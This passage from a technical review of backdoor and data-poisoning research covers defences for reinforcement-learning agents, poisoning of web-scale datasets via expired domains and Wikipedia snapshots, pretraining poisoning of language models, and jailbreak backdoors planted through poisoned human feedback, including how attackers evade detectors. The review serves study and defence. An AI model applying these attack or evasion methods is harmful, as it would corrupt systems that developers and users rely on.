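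Tests of newer defences have similar gaps. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences published since 2018, finds that only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet, and warns that good results on small datasets create a "false sense of security". Abbasi and colleagues point out that defences need different kinds of access, from the full training data to only the deployed model, so a single ranking would compare tools meant for different users. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests mislabelling and triggers on two sets of small greyscale images, but only with older classifiers such as support vector machines and random forests.

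Xu and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't expect poisons aimed at one image to leave detectable traces in the data as a whole. They propose using a clean model to identify the inputs that are easiest to attack and protecting those, and they want researchers to test attacks on the hardest ones. *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning poisoned training data by comparing it with examples the developer has verified. The first approach requires a clean model and the second requires a set of checked images, but a developer who scrapes all the training data from the web may have neither.

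## Tests of defences for reinforcement-learning policies

Defences for image classifiers often assume that every example has a correct label, that one class has one typical appearance, or that the developer can clean a fixed dataset and train on it again. None of these assumptions holds for policies. Defences built for policies often restore most of the return that a trigger destroys, at least in their designers' own tests, but nearly all of them need clean data or a simulator that the attacker hasn't touched.

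### Classifier defences on a poisoned Breakout agent

Kiourti and colleagues tested three defences designed for classifiers on their own poisoned Breakout agents. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of poisoned examples among the last-layer features of one class. It failed because the attacker had altered only 20,000 of 80 million training states, too few to form such a group.

It also failed when poisons made up 10 per cent of the samples (of the training set according to the text, but of the sample set according to a caption). Even in clean states, the agent seemed to choose the target action for two reasons. A player might move left to meet the ball, for instance, or to return to the middle. When k-means split the states into two groups, it separated the clean states by reason and put the poisons in with one set. With three groups the poisons did separate, but the researchers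 recognised this only because they knew which states they had poisoned. A developer wouldn't know how many groups to use, because the number of reasons for an action in clean states isn't known in advance.

They rejected spectral signatures without reporting a test. The method needs the training data, so it can't help a customer whose supplier ran the training. It also ends by retraining the network on the data that remain. If the developer sends the agent back into the same environment, it may meet new poisoned states. Ordinary classifier training isn't possible either, because nobody knows the correct action for each state, and the only available substitute is the poisoned agent's own choices. (This objection is weaker for offline training, where an algorithm can learn from whatever is left of the log.)

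The small number of poisons would be a problem here too. Suppose the agent takes each of Breakout's four actions equally often, so 20 million steps have the target action, and 10,000 of those are poisoned. Tran and colleagues' guarantee would then apply only if the average features of clean and poisoned steps were about 110 standard deviations apart, compared with 11 when 5 per cent of a class is poisoned.

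Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from the trained network, did better. It recovered a patch close to the real one from the agent whose backdoor had a target action. But it searches for a pattern that pushes many inputs towards one output, so it failed on the untargeted backdoor, which makes the agent act at random. There it returned four different patterns, one for each action. The paper's abstract concludes that existing defences "are not effective" in reinforcement learning, but that is too broad, since Neural Cleanse found the targeted trigger.

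Later tests also gave mixed results. *BehaviorGuard* reports that Neural Cleanse left a triggered Breakout agent with a return of 23, compared with 33 without a defence and 445 when no trigger was present. STRIP, another classifier defence, raised the return to 445. It blends each input with others and flags the input if the output hardly changes, so it doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger or retrain the network.

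### Removing the trigger from the observation

In 2022 Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed cleaning each observation before the agent sees it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, describe the procedure. The developer first collects states from a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary most. These directions, $u_1$ to $u_d$, span a *safe subspace* $E$. The defence then replaces every new state $s$ with its projection onto that subspace:

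$$\operatorname{Proj}_E(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top} s$$

The method's guarantee assumes that the attacker can add triggers only in the remaining directions. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) states this assumption formally. If a clean state $s$ lies in $E$ and the trigger $\delta$ lies entirely outside it, then $\operatorname{Proj}_E(s+\delta) = s$, so the agent sees the clean state and acts as if there were no trigger. In practice the developer has to estimate $E$ from a limited sample, which makes the guarantee approximate and probabilistic. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that manage radio networks, adds that the guarantee is finite only if triggered states stay bounded on average.

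Suppose a simplified Breakout screen has three values: whether the lower brick is present, whether the upper brick is present, and whether a corner pixel is lit. The ball can reach the upper brick only after the lower one has gone, so the clean states are $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0)$. These states vary only in the first two values, so the safe subspace spans those two directions. If an attacker lights the corner pixel, projecting onto this subspace turns $(1,1,1)$ back into $(1,1,0)$. But if the trigger is a missing upper brick behind an intact lower one, $(1,0,0)$, the projection changes nothing, because this state lies within the safe subspace even though it never occurs in normal play.

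Vyas and colleagues tried a trigger of this kind in the real game, a missing tile that the rules would not normally produce. With 32,768 clean samples, the defence neutralised a trigger consisting of a white square in the corner but did nothing against the missing tile. Changing the number of directions the defence kept made little difference. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

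Two other teams disagree about what the projection costs an agent that never meets a trigger. In Breakout, *BehaviorGuard* reports that it cut the return from 445 to 212, or 48 per cent of normal. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, found that the agent kept 94 per cent. The teams used different agents and scoring scales, and their samples of clean states may have differed too. (Chen and colleagues' table gives exactly the same averages and spreads with and without the trigger, both for this defence and for BIRD, so it is unclear whether they measured the two conditions separately.)

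### Searching for an opponent's trigger moves

In BACKDOORL, the trigger is a sequence of moves by the victim's opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a second agent to find such moves. The developer freezes the suspect agent and has the second agent play against it. The second agent moves for 10 steps in games with humanoids, or 40 in a game with ants, and receives the negative of the suspect's reward at each step. It then waits for 50 steps while the developer adds up the suspect's rewards. If the suspect collapses, the second agent receives a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise a penalty of 1,000.

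The wait is necessary because a poisoned agent takes several steps to fail. In tests with humanoids, detection improved as the wait grew longer, up to 50 steps. A humanoid counts as having collapsed if it falls. Ants are more stable, so the developer measures the suspect's losses $R$ in 500 runs against a motionless opponent and uses the threshold

$$T = \operatorname{median}(R) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \operatorname{median}\,|R - \operatorname{median}(R)|$$

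If the losses follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the median deviation comparable to a standard deviation, so a loss has to be about four standard deviations above the usual loss.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 poisoned and 50 benign agents for each type of agent and game, and classified all of them correctly. A single search for a trigger often failed, so they repeated the search from many random starting conditions and called an agent poisoned if any search succeeded. In the hardest case with ants, only 11.6 per cent of searches succeeded within 2,000 training rounds. At that rate, a developer would need 38 independent searches for a 99 per cent chance of finding the trigger. None of the 50 benign agents caused a false alarm, but with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

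The benign agents weren't an ideal comparison. The poisoned agents were LSTMs trained by imitation, whereas in three of the four games the benign agents were simpler networks without memory, trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the "triggers" may therefore have exploited a general weakness of imitation rather than the backdoor. In the sumo game, even an untrained searching agent could make poisoned agents fall, which Guo and colleagues blame on overfitting to normal opponents. An LSTM that had imitated only a good player would have been a better control.

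Once the search has found trigger moves, the developer can repair the agent. Guo and colleagues take recorded failures, search for actions that would have earned more reward, and train the agent to imitate those actions along with its normal play. This raised the agent's winning rate by at least 3 per cent more than the fine-tuning tried in the BACKDOORL paper.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and makes the planted behaviour less and less damaging until the search no longer finds it. In each of the four games, the attacker produced a poisoned agent that escaped detection within 10 to 13 rounds. But the trigger became much less effective, and the agents took 14 to 59 per cent longer to fail. In three games, they did almost as well against the trigger as benign agents did in normal play. This is encouraging evidence that an attacker must do less damage to evade the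 search, though it comes from one agent per game and one way of adapting.

### Searching by planning ahead

Plan2Cleanse searches with Monte Carlo tree search instead of a trained agent. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves, simulates what follows, and spends more time on branches where the suspect policy received little reward. When moves are continuous, such as forces on joints, it sometimes tries a completely random move and otherwise samples moves close to the most damaging one so far. The developer needs a simulator and the ability to query the suspect policy, but no clean data or access to the network's weights.

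Chen and colleagues counted how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes:

| Environment | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Radio network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Radio network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Radio network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

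With ant agents, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves. The limit of 1,000 episodes put it at some disadvantage, since in its original tests it had reached about 80 per cent with humanoids after 3,000 episodes. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in benign agents.

After deployment, the developer compares the opponent's moves with the triggers that the search found. If a move is close to one, the planner tries variations of the agent's actions in the simulator and picks the best. With humanoids, it simulates 500 possible futures of four steps each for every action it replaces. This raised the win rate against the trigger from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent after PolicyCleanse's repair. A benign agent won 47.0 per cent, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which can improve any agent's play. With ants, the repaired agent won 40.3 per cent and the planning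 agent 31.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. The search follows falling rewards, which help only if moves that resemble the trigger already do some harm. If an attacker thoroughly trains the agent to ignore near-matches, as Ashcraft and colleagues did with their wall colours, near-matches won't lower the reward, and the search can do little better than guess.

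### Looking inside the network

Vyas and colleagues looked for signs of a trigger in the policy network. They trained an agent to get across a grid with lava, using a cross of lava squares as the trigger. They recorded how strongly the network's neurons responded during 10,000 clean episodes and noted a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. If too many responses fall outside these ranges during an episode, the detector raises an alarm so that a human or a backup system can take over. The developer needs the network's weights and a clean environment, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

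The best version caught 92 per cent of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of clean ones. That may be too many false alarms if attacks are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. The researchers compared nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm levels each and highlighted the best combination. A developer without examples of the trigger couldn't identify it in the same way. But most of the sets did well, so the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice.

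It is less clear what the detector responds to. Vyas and colleagues showed that the poisoned agent's neurons react differently to the lava cross than to the goal, but an unpoisoned agent's neurons might too. They report no test with unfamiliar but harmless objects, which could also produce unusual responses.

BIRD, a defence from 2023, tries to repair the network. *BehaviorGuard* describes it as reconstructing the trigger and then fine-tuning the policy, while Chen and colleagues say it removes neurons sensitive to the backdoor. It needs the network's weights and clean data. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, BIRD raised the return of triggered agents from 33 to 404 in Breakout and from 141 to 1,631 in Seaquest, close to the normal returns of 445 and 1,663. It also worked on BACKDOORL's triggers, raising the win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 18 to 44 per cent, compared with 49 per cent without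 a trigger. The repair took a little over an hour.

The TrojAI programme, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA and NIST, supplied 300 models of agents on the lava grid for training and testing detectors. Vyas and colleagues report that Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) succeeded in two of its rounds by measuring how strongly small changes in an observation affect an agent's estimate of the advantage of its actions. Their detector learns from agents already labelled as clean or poisoned. Vyas and colleagues object that ordinary users lack the resources to train so many agents, although a company that supplies or certifies models might have them.

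### Watching the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard checks only the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. The developer first measures each action's average probability $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over clean runs. At each step, the defence works out how many standard deviations each action's current probability $p_k$ lies from its average. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the drift score $D$ is half the sum of the squares of these distances over all $K$ actions:

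$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\right), \qquad z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$$

Suppose each of four actions has an average probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The score then averages 2 in clean runs. If a trigger raises the probability of moving left to 0.99 and the other three actions share the rest equally, the score rises to 9.1. But a clean agent that is just as confident in moving left gets the same score, because the formula does not include the state of the game.

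To avoid reacting to such moments, BehaviorGuard intervenes only when the score stays above its clean 95th percentile for five steps in a row. If steps were independent, that would happen by chance about three times in ten million, but an agent's certainty usually lasts several steps. When it intervenes, the defence replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

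The main results give the share of the lost performance that each defence recovered, where 1 means complete recovery. SHINE, from 2024, also reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy:

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Attack that keeps rewards within their usual range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger spread over four steps | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
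| Sequence of moves by cooperating agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Defences meant to work against triggers in general can become much less effective when attackers avoid the signs those defences rely on. As a remedy, *BehaviorGuard* proposes monitoring actions instead of rewards or triggers. Its lead needs confirmation from another team, especially over SHINE, because Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's published performance even after running its official code and writing to its first author.

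In BehaviorGuard's own Breakout tests, agents surprisingly earned more with the trigger present and the defence on (518) than they did without a trigger (445). Over 1,000 episodes, that difference is far too large to be chance. The paper attributes such gains to regularisation. The game may also have run in nearly the same way each time, so that the sequence of most common actions was close to a recording of good play. Such a recording would be of little use to a robot that meets different obstacles on every trip.

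An attacker could also adapt to the five-step rule by showing the trigger for only one or two critical steps, which would never set off the correction. BadRL already activates its trigger only occasionally. *BehaviorGuard* leaves attackers who deliberately keep the drift small to future work, and acknowledges that developers may have to measure the clean averages again after a policy update or a change of opponents. However, the defence takes little computing time. It needed 19 minutes of preparation and then added about 18 per cent to the running time. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also aims to protect agents step by step during use.

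### Votes among separately trained agents

None of these detectors guarantees safety against every trigger. Levine and Feizi's voting method for images suggests how a guarantee could work for offline training. A developer would divide the recorded episodes into 50 groups, train one policy on each, and let the policies vote on every action, so each episode an attacker adds could change only one policy.

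Suppose that in some state 32 policies vote to brake and 18 to accelerate. Adding six poisoned episodes could at worst change the vote to 26 against 24, so the car would still brake. But a guarantee for a whole drive has to hold in every state along the way. If the vote at the next junction is 27 to 23, two poisoned episodes could produce a tie, so the drive is guaranteed safe against only one. Long tasks would therefore have weaker guarantees than single decisions, unless the votes were lopsided throughout.

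Online training has no such division. Each agent generates its own data, and if all the agents train in the same poisoned simulator, the attacker can influence every agent's vote.

### When the simulator itself is poisoned

| Defence | Needs the weights | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| State sanitisation | No | A sample of clean states |
| PolicyCleanse | Only for the repair | An environment with correct rewards |
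| Plan2Cleanse | No | A simulator that shows the damage |
| Activation monitoring | Yes | Clean episodes |
| BIRD | Yes | Clean data |
| Acharya and colleagues' detector | Yes | Labelled clean and poisoned agents |
| BehaviorGuard | No, only action probabilities | Runs without the trigger |

Daze, the attack in which a robot simulator punishes agents that ignore the trigger, undermines most of the entries in the last column, because a developer who collects "clean" states from such a simulator also collects triggered ones. State sanitisation, for example, keeps the directions with the most variance. Suppose the trigger lights one pixel in 1 per cent of states, and the ball in a game covers any given pixel in 0.2 per cent. If pixels varied independently, the trigger pixel would have a variance of 0.0099 and a ball pixel about 0.002, so a subspace large enough to include the ball would also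 include the trigger.

Searching for falling rewards would fail for a different reason. When an agent obeys the trigger in Daze's simulator, the simulator ignores the harmful action and the agent loses only one step. PolicyCleanse or Plan2Cleanse would find almost no drop in reward, although the same action could crash a real robot. Fine-tuning in that simulator would penalise the agent for unlearning the backdoor. BehaviorGuard and activation monitoring might work better, because a trigger in 1 per cent of steps hardly changes a 95th or 98th percentile.

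The developer therefore needs data from another source, such as a second simulator from an unrelated supplier or recordings from the physical system. Short recordings might be enough. *ORAN-DEFEND* used 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with only eight, though its triggers stayed outside the safe subspace, as the method assumes.

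## Evidence from web data, language models and reported cases

Laboratory studies usually start with the poisons already in the victim's training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could insert them. The researchers calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two popular image collections, and found no sign that anyone had done this.

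### Expired domains

Maintainers publish many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and developers download the images themselves. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address, while the caption on the list stays the same.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table shows five of the datasets. The shares for 1,000 dollars are minimums, and the last column follows from the other figures:

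| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for 1,000 dollars | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

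The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent for 1,000 dollars, but the figures in its table range from 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. The COYO-700M figure dates from the day the dataset was released. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the purchase. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for images. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to them. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper says the server ran for twelve months, but gives six months as the period for this count. They returned an error to every request,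 so nobody received a poisoned image.

They also tested whether poisoning such a small share would be enough. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, that an attacker could have controlled for 1,000 dollars, and then trained a model that matches images with captions. The attack got one particular image assigned to a chosen class 60 per cent of the time. They used ten classes, so this may be as few as six successes. A second attack, which aimed to make a safety filter reject a harmless image, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

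An attacker who can replace the picture paired with a caption has little need for clean-label poisons. Replacing the picture creates the same mismatch as changing a picture's label, and nobody checks 400 million pictures by eye. Clean-label attacks such as Poison Frogs are more relevant to smaller datasets that people do inspect.

### Wikipedia and the fixes

Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use complete copies that the site publishes twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but if an article is copied before they do, the false text stays in the copy. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so if it reached an article nine hours after starting last time, it will probably do so again. Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied to within about an hour, and roughly a third of reversions take longer than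 that.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates from past edits that an attacker could get malicious changes into 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, and a median of 8.2 per cent across 35 other languages. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that editing limits and blocked accounts would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia makes up 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a text collection for training language models, so 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia would be only about 0.1 per cent of the Pile.

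Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack completely, but it also rejects harmless images that have merely been resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who used the check would have thrown away 62 per cent of the available images. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes.

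The proposed fixes for Wikipedia are to copy articles in random order, or to hold each copy for a day and apply any reversions trusted editors make in that time. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. Neither fix works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original and no editors.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that developers' quality filters may remove poisoned text posted on a web page before it is used for training. It introduces a method for measuring how much of this text survives crawling, extraction and filtering.

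### A fixed number or a fixed share

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested attacks in which the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the poisoned share hardly matters. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

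They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones received much more clean data. The other half were smaller models trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

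The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in *perplexity* after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 a noticeable breakdown, and all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with a rise of more than 200.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed number with a fixed share of 0.1 per cent:

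| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If the share were what counted, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest.

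The earlier model of a trigger's weight in an image classifier may help explain why the number of poisons matters more than their share of the data. Clean images did not change that weight, so 75 poisons would still add about 0.15 to it in one pass even with twenty times as many clean images. Poisons aimed at an unaltered photograph lack this advantage, because more clean data can include more genuine images close to the target.

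Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents are enough to poison a language model "of any size". The experiments behind that figure stopped at 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The team chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code, for example, usually shows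 up reliably only after the model has learned to program.

Commercial models also undergo a lot of further training. Some backdoors outlast later safety training, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) studies the harder case of poisoned pretraining text that leads an agent to take a harmful action, such as running an attacker's code.

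Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting a page into the training data at all, rather than producing enough poisons. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could simply make that page longer. Carlini and colleagues' measurements therefore matter as much as the figure of 250.

### Poisoned human feedback

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model helpful and harmless. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score responses. The language model is the policy, its responses are the actions, and the reward model's scores are the rewards.

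An attacker who poisons the annotators' choices therefore has to corrupt the reward model first and then, through it, the language model. The first step resembles a backdoor attack on a classifier, because the reward model learns from labelled examples. The second resembles reward poisoning, except that the attacker can't set the rewards directly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found the first step easy and the second hard.

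Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger word, and picks the more harmful response each time. The reward model trains to reduce the loss

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(p,x_c) - r(p,x_r))}}$$

where $r(p,x)$ is the score for response $x$ to prompt $p$, $x_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $x_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. On the attacker's examples, that means scoring harmful responses higher when the trigger is present.

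Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 existing comparisons, using language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested how often the smaller reward model scored the safer response higher:

| Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent, was enough to make this reward model favour harmful responses more often than not when the trigger was present, without any loss of accuracy on normal prompts. (One passage of the paper gives the percentage as 0.05 by mistake.)

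The language model itself was much harder to corrupt. It was trained with PPO, the algorithm used in many of the attacks on game-playing agents, and tested on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. Harmful responses to the trigger became common only when 5 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned. The trigger word did not make an unpoisoned model's responses more harmful.

A rough calculation shows why the two steps need such different amounts of poison. Suppose a harmful response earns +1 when the reward model scores it higher and −1 otherwise. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, the reward model scores it higher 57.5 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.15. At 5 per cent, the average is 0.44. The attacker's prompts are also reused in the second step, where their share of the training is ten times as large at the higher rate. The total push towards harmful responses is therefore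 about 29 times as strong with only ten times as many poisons.

The attacker also has less control than TrojDRL's weak attacker, who had to wait for the agent to choose the target action but could then reward it directly. In this attack, the language model must first write a harmful response by itself, and the reward model must then score it highly.

Poisoning 5 per cent of the data would mean corrupting more than 2,100 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. Their setup also helped the attacker because it used the same prompts in both steps, had one person write each prompt and judge the responses, and included no check for bad labels. An attack limited to a single topic, murder, worked at 3 per cent but carried over poorly to other topics.

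Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisons matters more than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. Their evidence is that poisoning 3 per cent and running PPO twice over the prompts worked less well than poisoning 5 per cent and running it once, although it trained the model on more poisoned prompts (about 2,550 against 2,130). But the reward model was also less thoroughly poisoned at 3 per cent, as the table shows, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Testing them would require keeping the number of poisoned comparisons fixed and varying the number of clean ones.

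### Newer kinds of feedback

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons. This removes one of the attacker's two steps. Yet in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), after 10 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned, a Pythia model gave the attacker's desired response to only 30 per cent of new prompts, and a Qwen model to only 7 per cent.

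One explanation the paper offers is that DPO only teaches a model to prefer one response to another. For example, a model might write the attacker's response once in 10,000 attempts and the safe alternative once in 5,000. Training could reduce the safe response to once in a million without changing the rate of the attacker's. The model would then prefer the attacker's response by a hundred to one, but would still write it only once in 10,000 attempts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the broader point that preferences affect a policy less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

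In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, replaces human judgement. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes what it calls the first backdoor attack on RLVR. The attacker adds a small amount of poisoned data, so that a harmful response to the trigger earns a positive reward and a refusal earns a penalty. These rewards are similar to TrojDRL's +1 and −1, and there is no reward model for the attacker to corrupt first. The attack works through the training data, whereas Daze works through the simulator in which an agent practises.

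### Reported cases

Cinà and colleagues write that attackers already use poisoning in practice, while Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The two statements are compatible because Cinà and colleagues' examples involve crude abuse of chatbots that learned from anyone who talked to them, and the damage was obvious. One example is Microsoft's Tay, which was meant to learn from conversations with users but picked up offensive statements. Chinese and Korean chatbots had similar problems.

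In the closest of their examples to targeted poisoning, a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled "Jewish baby strollers", to manipulate Google's image search. The group deliberately used false labels to target one search phrase. But a search engine can return a mislabelled picture just because the words next to it match the query, so the case doesn't show that the group changed what a trained model had learned.

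Other people want to do as much damage as possible. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make these models useless. Poison Fountain, a project cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), is part of the same debate. If such a campaign worked, it would be indiscriminate poisoning rather than a targeted attack.

The case of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is less clear. ExecutiveGov cites one study that describes a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and another that found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. But many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they may cite a page that had no influence on their training.

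News reports also cover demonstrations that are easy to mistake for attacks. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable model write code with a serious security hole. She did the fine-tuning herself, so the experiment shows what a dishonest supplier could do, not what an outsider could do. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* also uses laboratory studies to explain the danger to businesses.

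Among these works, only Carlini and colleagues made a systematic search, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among the Conceptual Captions 3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 4 million domains had at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand of these, about one in a thousand, and found nothing malicious. Their comparison could also have missed images with only slight changes. They might easily have missed an attack with 1,000 images on a handful of domains.

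There is even less evidence for reinforcement learning. None of these studies and news reports describes a confirmed backdoor in a deployed policy, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* notes that even researchers have mostly tested their attacks in simulation. Carlini and colleagues measured image and text datasets, so their figures don't show how easily an outsider could poison simulators or robot logs.

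How much this lack of reports means depends on how likely a real backdoor would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company somewhere has deployed a poisoned policy. If such a backdoor had a 95 per cent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 0.6 per cent, but if the chance were only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 9.5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is probably nearer the truth, because a single crash in front of an unusual object would look like an ordinary failure.
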